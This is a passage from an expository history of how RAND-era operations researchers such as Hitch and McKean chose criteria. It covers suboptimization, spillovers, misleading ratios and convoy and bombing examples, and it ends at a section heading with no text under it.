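By 1956 Hitch had a fuller diagnosis, which borrowed two terms from Koopman. He said that analysts usually took the first obvious criterion and dashed on to less important but more congenial work. Others suffered from "authorititis" and let the customer choose the criterion. Hitch thought this amounted to letting the customer define the problem, which no self-respecting scientist would allow in his own field. Still others suffered from "mechanitis", using machines as a substitute for hard thinking. They wrote down every measure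 of merit and of effort that occurred to them, combined these in various ways and had the machines optimize for each combination.

The analyst with mechanitis still has to turn many answers into one. Hitch mocked the idea of doing this by something like a majority vote, on the principle that all criteria are equal. The result of such a vote depends on which criteria the analyst happens to list. Two of Paxson's three ratios favoured the lighter bomber and one the heavier, so the lighter would win two to one. If the team had added two ratios that favoured large aircraft, the heavier bomber would have won three to two, with no new information about either.

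The alternative was to pass all results to the customer, which Hitch thought combined both faults. The customer would know even less than the analyst about what each criterion implied, and would have several plausible and conflicting solutions to choose from.

It is harder to say how much of the choice the customer should have made. Morse and Kimball had insisted that the executive must help choose the criteria, with good reason, since the objectives are the executive's. McKean's division of labour seems the most sensible. The customer describes the general objectives, and the researcher usually has to find the proximate criterion, because judging whether a measurable quantity will track those objectives takes technical knowledge. On this view, a general should decide how much aircrews' lives matter compared with money, but should not have to work out whether damage per crew lost reflects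 that decision well.

Hitch gave two reasons for the neglect. Analysts had no body of theory to guide them, which he thought forgivable in a young field, but he was disturbed that most of them did not seem to want one. He suspected that they regarded thinking about criteria as philosophy because it involves value judgments, and so considered it not quite respectable for scientists. As a result, he said, the journals tended to carry articles on mathematical techniques from other disciplines, along with case studies in which analysts chose and reported their criteria casually.

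This was Hitch's impression, and he offered no count of articles to support it. There were exceptions even in the first year of the profession's journal. Within months of his article, Karchere and Hoeber (1953), in *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, followed it up with an economic analysis of how an army should choose criteria for allocating its resources. They quoted his remark that economic theory was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to explore such criteria. The remark was unfair to philosophers. McKean credited them, along with theologians, with constantly reminding people to examine their ends, and Abraham Kaplan had made much the same point about military worth at RAND in 1948. Paxson's team still used its three ratios two years after Kaplan's warning, which is the kind of practice Hitch was criticising.

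### Does the criterion matter more than the model?

In Hitch's experience, the results of an analysis were far more sensitive to the choice of criterion than to the choice of mathematical model, although analysts spent most of their effort on the model. He said it was hard to find cases in which the conclusions were not extremely sensitive to the criterion.

The one study he cited for this was Hurst's (1955) *Evaluating the Adequacy of Airport Parking Lots*, written for the Port of New York Authority, which managed the three major airports around New York. Waldron and Steinhardt (1956), in *Comments on "Evaluating the Adequacy of Airport Parking Lots"*, described the question as how many spaces an airport needs to cope adequately with the largest number of parked cars.

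In the example Hitch used, "adequately" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how often drivers may find the lot full, but that doesn't make the model less important. Suppose the daily peak number of cars follows a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The airport needs about 1,165 spaces if it will accept a full lot on 5 per cent of days, and about 1,233 if it will accept one on only 1 per cent. The stricter standard adds 68 spaces, whereas a forecast that put average demand 10 per cent too low would leave the airport 100 short. With other numbers, the choice of standard could matter more than the forecast error. One example of sensitivity to the criterion can't show that criteria generally matter more than models, and Hitch's footnote did not compare the two.

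In wartime work, changing only the criterion reversed the conclusion about the merchant ships' guns. But when Weaver's statisticians compared guns for a fighter, the best gun depended on their assumptions about the target's vulnerability.

Paxson's bombing study is the most interesting test because his team applied three criteria to one model. Changing the criterion greatly changed the bomber's weight but not its type of engine, which was the main point in dispute. The Air University's objections about the budget and the single strike were relevant to the engine, and both seem at first to concern the assumptions.

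Hitch could have replied that the three ratios were similar, since all of them measured damage in a single attack, and that a really different criterion might well have led to a different engine. Watts goes further and treats the single strike as an implicit criterion, because Paxson's team assumed that one all-out attack was the right setting for measuring success. This view is reasonable, but it means that whether the criterion matters enormously or very little depends on whether the analyst counts the scenario as part of the criterion or part of the model.

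Hitch's claim is therefore best read as an experienced practitioner's judgment. His practical request was much more modest, that analysts give criteria as much attention as models and computing techniques, and at least stop choosing criteria casually. The example of the merchant ships' guns is enough to justify that request. But more care would not have removed the whole difficulty, part of which McKean traced to how governments and firms divide up their decisions.

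## When does optimizing the parts fail to serve the whole?

No government or large firm can compare every use of every dollar in one place, so it delegates. Top officials divide the U.S. federal budget among departments such as Interior, Defense and Agriculture. Administrators below them divide it among projects, and others decide how to run each project. In a corporation, delegation extends down to the foreman who schedules the work. McKean called it "suboptimization" when an administrative level below the highest chooses from a relatively narrow list of options. He thought individuals do it too when they first decide how much to spend on clothing and food and then choose particular suits and cuts of meat.

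In this sense the word is neutral, and a department that suboptimizes may be doing what its superiors would want. RAND's summary of Hitch's article, which RAND listed as *Suboptimization in Operations Problems*, mentions the possibilities of suboptimizing as well as the limitations and dangers. Later usage mostly emphasized the dangers. By 1960, writers on management were using the term to make the point that improving one operation need not improve the organization, and people came to use the word to criticize a department that does well at everyone else's expense.

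McKean illustrated the criticism of suboptimization with a football player who makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal. Similarly, a foreman who tries to minimize the number of rejected parts each month may improve his own figures but reduce the firm's profits, perhaps by slowing the line.

For suboptimization to work, lower-level criteria have to be consistent with higher-level ones. We can make this precise. Let x and x′ be two options open to a department, and let r be whatever everyone else in the organization does. The department's criterion C is consistent with the organization's utility U if

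C(x) > C(x′) implies U(x, r) > U(x′, r)

for every r that might occur. The department can then ignore the rest of the organization and still choose well. McKean's practical version was that lower-level analysts should use the criterion that top executives would adopt if they had to examine that particular problem themselves.

Choosing a criterion for one part of an organization is hard even when the problem is routine. Suppose an oil company wants the cheapest way of storing its products without letting them spoil. "Spoil" could refer to the gum content after two months, or after six, or to sediment, colour or ash. McKean thought that a petroleum expert could list a dozen such variables. The storage department can't tell from its own work which of them matter, because that depends on how they affect the company's sales.

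### The Golden Rule

Suboptimization works best when the values of the parts add up. Hitch's article gave what he called a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. In its familiar economic form, the rule is that the last unit of a resource should add the same value in every use. If it adds more in one use than in another, moving a unit to the better use raises the total. *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (1953), a three-page companion by Hitch's RAND colleague Andrew Marshall, proved the theorem behind the rule for a simple case and referred readers to a paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow for a more general one.

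Suppose that McKean's machinery firm has $100,000 to divide between its delivery and production departments. If delivery gets d thousand dollars and production gets p thousand, the revenue they bring in, also in thousands, is

V = 40√d + 30√p, where d + p = 100

An even split brings in about $495,000. At that point, one more dollar would bring in about $2.83 in delivery but only $2.12 in production, so the firm should move money to delivery. The marginal values are 20/√d and 15/√p, which are equal when delivery has $64,000 and production has $36,000. The last dollar then brings in $2.50 in each, and total revenue is $500,000, the most the firm can get.

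Headquarters can find this split without knowing either department's formula, and neither department needs to know anything about the other. Headquarters can set a minimum amount that the last dollar a department spends must bring in, then ask each department how much money it wants on those terms. At $2.00, delivery will ask for $100,000 and production for $56,250, which together exceed the $100,000 the firm has. Headquarters then raises the minimum until the requests add up to $100,000, which happens at $2.50.

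The rule of equalizing marginal values depends on diminishing returns. If each department's revenue equaled the square of its budget, an even split would still equalize the marginal values but would produce the least total revenue. With a total budget of 100, an even split would bring in 50² + 50² = 5,000, while giving everything to one department would bring in 10,000.

### Spillovers between departments

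A spillover is a cost or benefit that falls outside the unit whose choice is being analysed. McKean pointed out that if the firm used its own trucks for some deliveries, it might have to ship other goods in less than full carloads, which would raise another department's costs. Suppose that every dollar the delivery department spends on trucks costs the rest of the firm $1.50 in this way. What the firm now gets is

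V = 40√d + 30√p − 1.5d

If the departments keep counting only the revenue each brings in, they will still settle on $64,000 and $36,000. Their own figures will look as good as before, but the firm will be left with $404,000. The best split is now about $35,000 for delivery and $65,000 for production, which would leave the firm with $426,000.

The split is wrong for the firm because the spillover grows with delivery's spending. If other departments lost $96,000 under every split, the old split would leave the firm just as poor, but no other split would be better. An analyst therefore needs to know how much a spillover changes with the department's choice, and even a large total may not matter.

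Spillovers can also be benefits. The firm could sell advertising space on its trucks or use the space to advertise its own products, and owning trucks might give it more choice about where to put new plants. McKean advised analysts looking for the cheapest way to do a fixed job to put a value on such extra gains and deduct it from the cost. If trucks cost $50,000 a year and air freight $45,000, advertising worth $8,000 would make the trucks cheaper. But the gain would probably appear in the sales department's accounts, where the person comparing trucks with air freight might never see it.

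Departments can also misjudge the cost of things they already have. Suppose the firm has idle trucks that it bought for $5,000 each. It could sell them for $2,000 each, but another department needs trucks and would otherwise have to pay $3,000 for equivalent ones. Using a truck for deliveries therefore costs the firm the $3,000 it would save by giving the truck to that department. The original price is irrelevant. A delivery department that looks only at its own choices would use the $2,000 resale price. McKean thought this mistake was usually unimportant in private firms, since markets provide so many prices to check against, but could matter a good deal in costing military operations, where assets such as bomber bases have no resale market.

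Following Hitch, McKean compared these discrepancies to the one economists already discussed between private and social cost. A factory that burns soft coal pays for the coal, but its neighbours pay higher laundry bills and possibly higher doctors' bills. A firm that trains machinists may also benefit society in ways it isn't paid for. Economists usually argued that society would use its resources better if firms had to bear the major indirect costs of their actions. A department can likewise impose costs on the rest of its firm that it doesn't bear itself.

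By analogy, one remedy is for headquarters to charge the delivery department $1.50 for each dollar it spends on trucks. Delivery's own criterion then becomes 40√d − 1.5d, and the two departments will arrive at the right split if they equalize their marginal values as before.

But this charge is much harder to set than the $2.50 figure. Headquarters could find the $2.50 by adding up requests, but finding the $1.50 requires measuring the harm that trucks do elsewhere in the firm. Delivery has no reason to look for that harm, and the other departments have some reason to exaggerate it. Internal prices can align departments' decisions with the firm's interests once someone understands the spillover, but they do little to help anyone discover it.

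### Clothing and grenades

The U.S. military was already trying internal prices when McKean spoke in 1953. The Defense Department ran some activities as if they were private manufacturers or shops. The Navy, for example, sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of providing them free on request. The units then had to consider that these goods and services had other uses.

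McKean thought that whether units should be guided by prices and allowances depended on the criterion problem. If these led units to choose as the top level would want, they would probably save real resources. If not, some other arrangement was likely to be better. He expected soldiers who bought their clothes from an allowance to take about as much care of them as the Defense Department wanted. But if they bought rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might fit the department's objectives rather poorly.

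McKean didn't explain the difference, but spillovers seem to account for it. A soldier who mends his trousers saves the price of a new pair and harms nobody, but one who saves money by carrying fewer grenades makes everyone near him less safe. Suppose a grenade costs $3, and carrying it is worth $2 to the soldier and $2 to each of nine others in his squad. He won't buy it, even though it's worth $20 to the squad. The Army could in principle subsidize grenades until he bought the right number, but it would have to know what that number was, and then it might as well issue them.

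### An opponent who replies

Unlike the machinery firm, military planners face an enemy who may respond to their actions in one place by acting in another. In *On Suboptimization*, Danskin (1966) examined whether planners can still solve such problems one part at a time. He worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, which did for the U.S. Navy much of what RAND did for the Air Force.

Danskin began with the case where there is no enemy. Suppose a planner divides one unit of resources between two systems whose values add, for a total of F(x) + G(z), where x and z are the allocations within each system. If the best overall plan gives the first system a share a, its allocation within that system must be the best possible use of a. Otherwise the planner could improve the whole plan by allocating the same share better. So the planner can solve each system separately for every possible share, add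 the resulting values for each split, and pick the split with the highest total. Danskin called this the suboptimization principle.

The principle also holds for a game in which each side's plan is the best response to the other's, so that neither side would gain by changing its plan alone. If the enemy's plan stays fixed, reallocating the same resources within the first system can't improve the total, because the planner's plan is already the best against the enemy's. Since the reallocation doesn't affect the second system, it can't improve the first system either. The same reasoning applies to the enemy, so the part of the overall solution that covers each system is also a solution for that system alone.

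Danskin showed that the principle can fail in max-min problems, where one side commits to a plan and the enemy sees it and then replies. The first side wants the plan that leaves it best off after the enemy's best reply.

His own example uses exponential functions, but a simpler one shows how the failure happens. Suppose an air force has a northern and a southern base, and the enemy can attack only one of them. In the north, the air force can spend a fixed sum on full shelters, on partial shelters and some extra bombers, or entirely on extra bombers. With full shelters, the northern base would have 6 usable bombers if left alone and 5 after an attack. With partial shelters it would have 9 or 2, and with no shelters 10 or 0. The air force has no decision to make about the southern base, which would have 10 usable bombers if left alone and 4 after an attack. The enemy can see the shelters before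 choosing a target.

| Northern plan | Bombers left if the enemy attacks north | Bombers left if the enemy attacks south | Bombers left after the enemy's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shelters | 5 + 10 = 15 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 |
| Partial shelters | 2 + 10 = 12 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 12 |
| No shelters | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 |

Partial shelters are best for the air force as a whole, but the northern commander would never choose them, whatever headquarters told him to expect. If he expects an attack, he should build full shelters, which save the most bombers at his base, and otherwise he should build none. Either way, the enemy's response leaves the air force with 10 bombers instead of 12. Even a perfect forecast doesn't help, because the enemy will attack the north if it has partial shelters, and a commander who knew this and assumed the attack would come whatever he built would switch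 to full shelters. The enemy would then attack the south.

The northern shelters affect the southern base only through the enemy's choice of target. The enemy has one attack and will use it wherever it does the most damage, so building shelters in the north can shift the attack to the southern base. This spillover exists even though the total number of bombers is simply the sum of those at the two bases.

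In Danskin's example, a planner divides resources among three systems. The best overall plan gives 46.5 per cent to the first, nothing to the second and the rest to the third. Danskin then takes the first two systems alone, with the same 46.5 per cent to divide between them and the same enemy resources against them. The best plan for this pair gives something to both. A planner who solved for these two systems together and then added the third would not find the best overall plan.

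The 1968 version of *On Suboptimization*, published in the journal *Operations Research*, states the condition more generally. The principle can't be applied to a max-min problem when the max-min is less than the min-max, which is the value when the enemy has to commit first. In the table, the max-min is 12. If the enemy had to choose first, the air force would respond to a northern attack with full shelters and keep 15 bombers, or to a southern attack with no shelters and keep 14. The enemy would therefore attack the south, and the min-max would be 14. Moving second lets the enemy leave the air force with two fewer bombers.

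Danskin concluded that when there is conflict, one can't be sure of solving the whole by considering its parts one at a time. This is a fair warning but slightly broader than his proof, since he had shown that some conflicts can be solved that way. The order of moves matters, and it is often unfavourable to defence planners, because air bases take years to build and an enemy can photograph them before choosing its own move.

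### How large should a convoy be?

In the wartime study of convoy size, a criterion that suited one part of the war effort differed from what the whole required. British analysts under the physicist Patrick Blackett found in their data that the number of ships sunk did not depend on the size of the convoy, according to a Naval Submarine League review of a book on their work. If so, a ship in a large convoy was much safer than one in a small convoy.

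American figures showed the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a U.S. Navy report on antisubmarine warfare, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships, and those of 50 to 69 lost an average of 1.0, with almost the same number of escorts. The larger convoys had about three times as many ships, so each ship in them was about a third as likely to be lost.

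A plausible reason for this is that a submarine fired from the side of a convoy, and a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could pass through only three or four columns of ships. The pattern did not hold for very small convoys, where each added ship was another target within range. American submarines sank an average of 0.23 ships when they met a lone Japanese ship and 1.07 when they met a convoy of ten.

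The Navy's analysts then calculated how much safer ships would be in larger convoys. If ten merchant ships and one escort become ready each day, the Navy can send 30 ships with three escorts every three days, or 90 ships with nine escorts every nine days. The larger convoy also gets three times as many hours of air cover per day, because fewer convoys are at sea. Combining these effects, the analysts estimated that a ship in a 90-ship convoy would be about one-tenth as likely to be sunk as a ship in a 30-ship convoy. They wrote that, for the greatest safety, convoys should be as large as possible, and larger than had been normal even in the Atlantic.

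The one-tenth figure is much less reliable than the one-third figure. None of the 114 convoys had more than 69 ships, and the analysts admitted that their curves for aircraft rested on "indirect and devious reasoning". But the direction of the effect was well supported, and the authorities did increase convoy sizes.

A ship's chance of being sunk is a sensible criterion for an escort commander, but the country wanted the cargo. A 90-ship convoy delays it, because the early arrivals wait in port while the rest gather, and the ships compete for berths when they all reach the other side. This is a mild form of the harbour plan in Hitch's convoy screen example. The navy gets credit for the ships saved, while the ports and everyone waiting for the goods bear the delay.

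The Navy's analysts themselves recognized that larger convoys could reduce the cargo delivered by keeping ships in port longer. In their example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 days in port when they have 90. They put the loss of cargo at 20 per cent and compared it to sinking a fifth of the ships at once. The exact figure is about 17 per cent, because the cycle lengthens from 25 days to 30, but the comparison is sound. The analysts thought the delay was tolerable only if the larger convoys would save a comparable number of ships.

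How long that takes depends on the danger. Suppose 30-ship convoys lose 3 per cent of their ships in each cycle, 90-ship convoys lose about a tenth as many, and nobody replaces the losses. The larger convoys would be better from the first day by the escort commander's criterion, but they would carry less cargo per day for about the first five months and would not catch up in total cargo delivered until about the eleventh month. With heavier losses, they would catch up sooner.

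The analysts asked the same question about whether to use convoys at all. They examined the American coastal trade in June 1943, when ships spent nearly half their time in port waiting for a convoy to form, and faster ships lost time at sea by keeping to the convoy's speed. Convoyed ships carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried sailing alone. But the analysts assumed that ships sailing alone would be sunk at a rate of 20 per cent for each month at sea, compared with 4 per cent in convoy.

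On these figures, ships sailing alone carry more cargo each month for about three months, until too many have been sunk. Because of that early lead, their total cargo stays ahead for six or seven months. The analysts concluded that the value of convoying depended partly on how much longer the war would last, which an escort commander could not be expected to know. They also noted that going without convoys in a long war would be worse than using them in a short one, and that this might justify caution.

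Total cargo was a much better criterion than the chance of being sunk, but it was still a proxy. At the assumed loss rates, the two policies would have delivered about the same amount after seven months, but about 85 per cent of the convoyed ships would still be afloat, compared with just over a third of the others. A count of cargo delivered by that date omits the value of the surviving ships and their crews, just as Paxson's damage per dollar omitted the value of bombers that came home.

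## Which kinds of criteria give wrong answers, and why?

Hitch and McKean (1960) devoted a chapter of *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* to the criterion problem and listed common mistakes. As Watts reproduces it, the list has four entries: overlooking the absolute size of the gain or cost, fixing the gain or cost at the wrong size, neglecting spillovers, and using the wrong concept of cost or gain. McKean had already discussed such errors and how to guard against them in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures* (1957). His longer list in Quade's *Analysis for Military Decisions* (1964), a volume of RAND lectures for decision makers rather than analysts, kept the four errors from 1960 and added four more: ignoring uncertainty, ignoring time, using an "overdetermined" test, and applying good criteria to the wrong problems.

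The lists came from experience rather than a count of published studies, and their entries overlap. An analyst can make several of these mistakes in a row, starting from the sensible-sounding instruction to get the most gain at the least cost.

### The most gain at the least cost

A test is overdetermined when no single choice can satisfy it. McKean's 1964 lecture compared two bombing systems, one that would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion and one that would destroy 200 for $50 billion. The Air Force could also buy neither. The larger system does the most damage but buying nothing costs the least, so an analyst told to find the most damage at the least cost has no answer.

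In symbols, if G is gain and K is cost, the test asks for an option x such that

G(x) ≥ G(y) and K(x) ≤ K(y) for every other option y

Such an option exists only if it is at least as good as every other on both counts. Since doing nothing is usually cheapest, this hardly ever happens.

The test can still remove bad options. If a third system would destroy 150 targets for $60 billion, nobody should buy it, because the $50 billion system would destroy more targets for less money. But the original two systems would both remain on the list. When officials get an answer to such an instruction, somebody has decided how much extra cost the extra gain is worth, and that person may well have been an analyst who never mentioned the decision.

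The same trouble arises with two kinds of gain. Hitch pointed out in 1956 that a formation of warships around a convoy nearly always has both a defensive use, protecting the merchant ships, and an offensive one, sinking submarines. He rejected finding the best formation for each purpose and then somehow combining the two. Suppose escorts protect the ships best from two miles out and hunt submarines best from ten. At six miles they might be too far out to cover the ships and too close to find many submarines, so the compromise could be worse than either formation.

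### Why ratios mislead

A ratio combines gain and cost into one number that does have a maximum. McKean's two systems show that one such ratio, targets destroyed per dollar, is a flawed criterion, though he thought it sounded reasonable. The table assumes that the Air Force can buy either system, but not several of the smaller one.

| Test | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most targets per dollar | $1 billion system | 10 targets per billion dollars, against 4 |
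| Most targets for a budget of $1 billion | $1 billion system | The other is unaffordable |
| Most targets for a budget of $50 billion | $50 billion system | 200 targets, against 10 |
| Cheapest way to destroy at least 10 targets | $1 billion system | Both can do it, and this costs less |
| Cheapest way to destroy at least 100 targets | $50 billion system | The other can't do it |

The ratio of damage to cost favors the same system no matter how much the Air Force can spend or needs to destroy. A criterion that fixes the budget or the required level of damage takes those amounts into account. McKean objected to the ratio because the cheaper system might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

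He had already stated the general principle in his 1953 lecture: the right quantity to maximize is gains minus costs, not gains divided by costs. Suppose that destroying a target has a known dollar value. The larger system destroys 190 more targets for $49 billion more, or about $258 million for each additional target. If a target is worth $300 million, the smaller system yields a net gain of $2 billion and the larger one $10 billion. The smaller system is the best choice only if a target is worth between $100 million and $258 million. Below that range, the Air Force should buy neither. Nobody had such a value for Soviet targets, and ranking the systems by their ratios only hides the need for one.

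McKean expected the ratio to favour old weapons. His smaller system was already on hand and fairly simple to maintain, so its $1 billion cost did not include the purchase price. Leaving that price out is correct, because the Air Force has already spent the money. The system's low cost is therefore real, and the mistake is to treat a cheap way of destroying 10 targets as a substitute for a way of destroying 200.

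A ratio does no harm in two situations. One is when the scale is the same for every option. If every option costs $50 billion, the one that destroys the most targets per dollar also destroys the most targets, and if every option destroys 200 targets, the one with the best ratio is also the cheapest. The first of the 1950 bombing study's three ratios was safe in this respect because the budget was fixed.

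The other case in which the ratio picks the right system is when returns are constant and the Air Force can buy as many copies as it likes. Fifty copies of McKean's smaller system would then destroy 500 targets for $50 billion, compared with 200 for the larger system. But each copy would have to find new targets, get through the defences as easily as the first, and cost no more. An old weapon already in stock would fail the last condition, because a second one would have to be built. Even when all the conditions hold, the ratio shows which system to buy but not how many.

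In their 1951 paper, RAND's economists gave two reasons why maximizing physical output per unit of a physical input will normally lead to an inefficient choice. The first is diminishing returns. Doubling one input while holding the others constant hardly ever keeps doubling the output, so the ratio is highest at a small scale. In 1953 McKean mentioned a sales department that tries to maximize sales per dollar of selling expense. Suppose spending $1,000 brings in $50,000 of sales and spending $10,000 brings in $200,000. The ratio falls from 50 to 20, so the department would spend $1,000. But if the firm keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales before selling expenses, it earns $9,000 by spending $1,000 and $30,000 by spending $10,000.

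RAND's later study of air bases provides real figures with the same pattern. A B-47 bomber could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. By Watts's account, extending that radius to 3,600 miles by refuelling in the air tripled the cost of the basing system. A radius of 4,200 miles cost five times as much as the original, and 5,200 miles ten times as much. If the original cost is one unit, the radius per unit of cost fell from 1,750 miles to 1,200, 840 and then 520. An analyst who maximized miles per dollar would never refuel a bomber, although an unrefuelled B-47 could not have flown from the continental United States to Moscow and back.

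The second reason is that more than one input is scarce. An organization that tries to get the most output from one input will waste the others. McKean gave the example of an office that judges itself by letters written per typist. Suppose it has ten typists, who cost $3,000 a year each and write 40 letters a day each. It could hire five more typists and produce 600 letters a day for $45,000 a year. Or it could hire ten clerks at $2,500 a year each to fold, address and file, which would let the original typists write 60 letters a day each and produce the same 600 letters for $55,000 a year. Only the second plan would raise letters per typist, so the office would choose it and pay $10,000 a year more for the same output.

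The bombing study's other two ratios have this defect too. An analyst maximizing damage per crew lost would spend any amount of money to save one more crew. A government might value crews very highly, but it would hardly want to spend without limit to save them.

Returns do not always diminish in war, and a ratio can also mislead by favouring too large a force. Suppose that a city's defences can shoot down eight bombers in a raid, however many attack. If ten attack, two get through, or 0.2 for each bomber sent. If 20 attack, 12 get through, or 0.6 each, and if 100 attack, 92 get through, or 0.92 each. An analyst who maximized this ratio would always recommend a bigger raid, even after the attackers had run out of targets. This helps explain McKean's remark that a ratio test could lead to a system of any size, from cheap, feeble weapons to one costing $500 billion. In RAND's *Increasing returns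 in military production functions* (1966), the economist Malcolm Hoag considered the related question of when analysts must settle the level of resources before they compare marginal costs and effects.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara nevertheless defined cost-effectiveness as a ratio, combat effectiveness per dollar spent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That definition is open to all of these objections, but his procedure for strategic weapons was better. He first asked for the number, types and locations of the targets, then how many weapons of what size it would take to destroy them, and only then how best to deliver those weapons. The first two steps fixed the scale, which removed most of the danger of using a ratio, but they also made the result depend heavily on whether the list of targets was the right length.

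The issue persists in civilian work. *Three criteria for evaluating social programs*, an article on cost-benefit analysis, examines the benefit-cost ratio and two other tests, and criticizes some criteria for leaving out the scale of a programme.

### Fixing the wrong objective

An analyst who stops using ratios usually fixes either the gain or the cost and optimizes the other. Choosing the cheapest way to reach a fixed objective is only as good a criterion as the objective itself, and in 1953 McKean called it often satisfactory but by no means ideal.

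With McKean's two systems, a requirement to destroy 10 targets costs $1 billion to meet, and a requirement to destroy 11 costs $50 billion. Nobody would knowingly pay $49 billion for the eleventh target. But an analyst who is told to require 11 can correctly calculate the cheapest way to destroy them, and the person who set the requirement may never learn how much one target fewer would have saved.

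Options usually lie closer together than that, but the chosen level still matters. The air base study, for example, worked out the cost of a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the Soviet Union's war industry. Suppose that each additional group of bombers destroys the same fraction of what is still standing. Destroying 90 per cent would then take about 43 per cent more bombers than destroying 80 per cent, and destroying 99 per cent would take nearly three times as many. The level can also change which system is best. The Air University argued along these lines that the 1950 bombing study had favoured turboprops because its budget was small.

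An objective can also be of the wrong kind, so that setting it at a different level doesn't help. McKean mentioned government offices that measure their efficiency by the number of licences granted per dollar spent. If the licences are for driving, an office could improve its figure by abolishing the driving test. Fixing the number of licences and minimizing the cost would correct the fault in the ratio, but skipping the test would still be cheapest. Neither criterion measures how well the office keeps unfit drivers off the road while letting the others on, which is its purpose.

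### Using the wrong costs

To an economist, the cost of using something is whatever else one could have done with it. McKean used the example of idle trucks that another department needed to show that the original price or the resale price can misstate this cost. Hitch was more worried about analysts who avoided money as a measure. He agreed with Koopman that using money to measure effort caused some glaring errors, but he guessed that failing to use it caused more. He had the impression that most scientists and engineers in operations research were uncomfortable with money and preferred physical measures, such as man-hours, tons of steel or total waiting time.

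Suppose one design for a bridge needs 100 tons of steel and 20,000 hours of labour, and another needs 130 tons and 12,000 hours. An engineer who minimized steel would choose the first. But if steel costs $150 a ton and labour $2 an hour, the first bridge costs $55,000 and the second $43,500. These prices reflect, at least roughly, what the steel and labour are worth in other uses, which is why Hitch considered money an adequate, though imperfect, common measure in many circumstances.

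He did not want analysts to use it everywhere. He thought money costs were irrelevant in many problems, including all of Koopman's examples. A commander deciding where to put six escorts around a convoy gains nothing from knowing what the Navy paid for them. Using them there that day means giving up the protection they could provide somewhere else, which has no market price.

An analysis that ignores spillovers also gets costs wrong, because it leaves out effects beyond the unit under study. Watts suggests that the 1950 bombing study made this error, because choosing turboprops would have ignored the consequences of not adopting the jet engines that have powered Air Force fighters and bombers ever since. This is plausible, but the effect may have been small, since the Air Force already had jet bombers on order and would have gained experience with large jets whatever it chose next.

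### Ignoring time and uncertainty

Costs and gains come at different times, and an analyst who looks at only part of the period can rank the options wrongly. The bombing study's budget covered only four years. Suppose that one bomber costs $1 million to buy and $1 million a year to run, while a sturdier one costs $4 million to buy and $400,000 a year to run. Over four years the first costs $5 million and the second $5.6 million. Over ten years the first costs $11 million and the second $8 million. The totals are equal at five years, so an analyst using a four-year budget would choose the first bomber, which is the wrong choice if the Air Force keeps its bombers for ten years.

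Adding up the dollars isn't quite right either, because money the Air Force doesn't spend until later is worth something in the meantime. If the Air Force discounts future spending at 10 per cent a year and pays running costs at the end of each year, the sturdier bomber needs a little more than seven years to catch up. The analyst has to choose a period and a discount rate, and either choice can determine which bomber looks better.

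Uncertainty causes a subtler mistake, which Hitch mentioned in his comments on Koopman. The analyst works out the result for average conditions and treats it as the average result. Suppose the Air Force wants to destroy 40 targets, each of which takes one bomber. One plan sends 100 bombers straight through the Soviet defences, which are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, 90 bombers will get through, and if they are strong, 10 will. Another plan sends a smaller force around the defences, and 35 bombers will get through in either case.

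Judging the two plans by the average number of bombers that get through ranks them in the wrong order. Under the first plan, 90 bombers get through half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 50. Only 40 are needed to destroy all 40 targets, and the extra 50 in the good case can't make up for the 30 missing in the bad one. The first plan therefore destroys an average of 25 targets, while the second destroys 35 every time.

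Even the average of 25 may not be the right basis for a decision, depending on the government's attitude to risk. The government might care most about avoiding the case in which only 10 targets are destroyed, because an enemy who expected that result might not be deterred.

### Repairing a criterion with constraints

A criterion that gives one silly answer can give another if the analyst responds, naturally enough, by forbidding the first. In Hitch's convoy example, an analyst who ruled out keeping every ship in harbour would next choose dense escort screens around a few convoys.

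Suppose the analyst then requires all ten convoys to sail. He could send a dozen ships in each, which gives the escorts a shorter perimeter to guard, and leave most of the cargo on the docks. If he sets a minimum cargo for each convoy, he could send them all on a long detour away from the submarines. If he limits the length of the voyage, he could hold every convoy in port until a storm makes attack difficult. Adding rules doesn't remove the cause, which is that the criterion gives no credit for moving goods across the ocean.

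These rules have two weaknesses. As with the dense screens, an analyst may stop adding rules once the answer looks reasonable, even if it is still bad. A rule also protects the aim missing from the criterion only up to the limit it sets. If every convoy must carry at least 80,000 tons and smaller convoys are easier to screen, the best-scoring plan will carry exactly 80,000 tons, even if carrying 20,000 more would weaken the screen only slightly.

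This explains Hitch's warning about criteria that repeatedly need new constraints. One added constraint might correct an oversight, but needing a third or fourth suggests that the criterion measures something rather different from the objective and that other omissions remain.

There is still a good case for constraints when the aims left out are few and known. Suppose the true value U depends only on the criterion C and the other aims A₁ to Aₙ, and rises with each of them. Let x* be a plan with the highest U, and suppose we require every plan to do at least as well as x* on each of the other aims. Of the plans that meet this requirement, the one with the highest C does at least as well as x* on C, because x* meets the requirement too. Its true value is therefore at least as high as that of x*, so it is also a best plan.

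A single added rule was enough for the convoy plans in the earlier table because the only other aim concerned how much cargo sailed.

The argument holds only if the list includes every aim and the analyst sets the limits at the right levels, and both conditions are hard to meet. If the list leaves out an aim, the chosen plan can do arbitrarily badly on it. The right levels depend on the best plan, which the analyst hasn't found yet. A limit that is too loose sacrifices some of the aim it protects, and one that is too strict may exclude the best plan. If only one or two aims are missing, the analyst can try several limits and see what would be lost under each, but he can't do this for a dozen aims, including some that nobody has thought of.

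Hitch allowed that the probability of keeping submarines out might be a good criterion for "some highly constrained low-level problems". An escort commander who has been given one convoy, a sailing date, a route and six escorts can't keep the ships in harbour or send them by a more southerly route. He has little left to decide except where to put the escorts, and the criterion works well for that. His superiors set these constraints in his orders and, if they chose sensibly, took the flow of cargo into account. An analyst who adds constraints one by one to an open problem can't be sure that they take it into account.

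### A good criterion for the wrong problem

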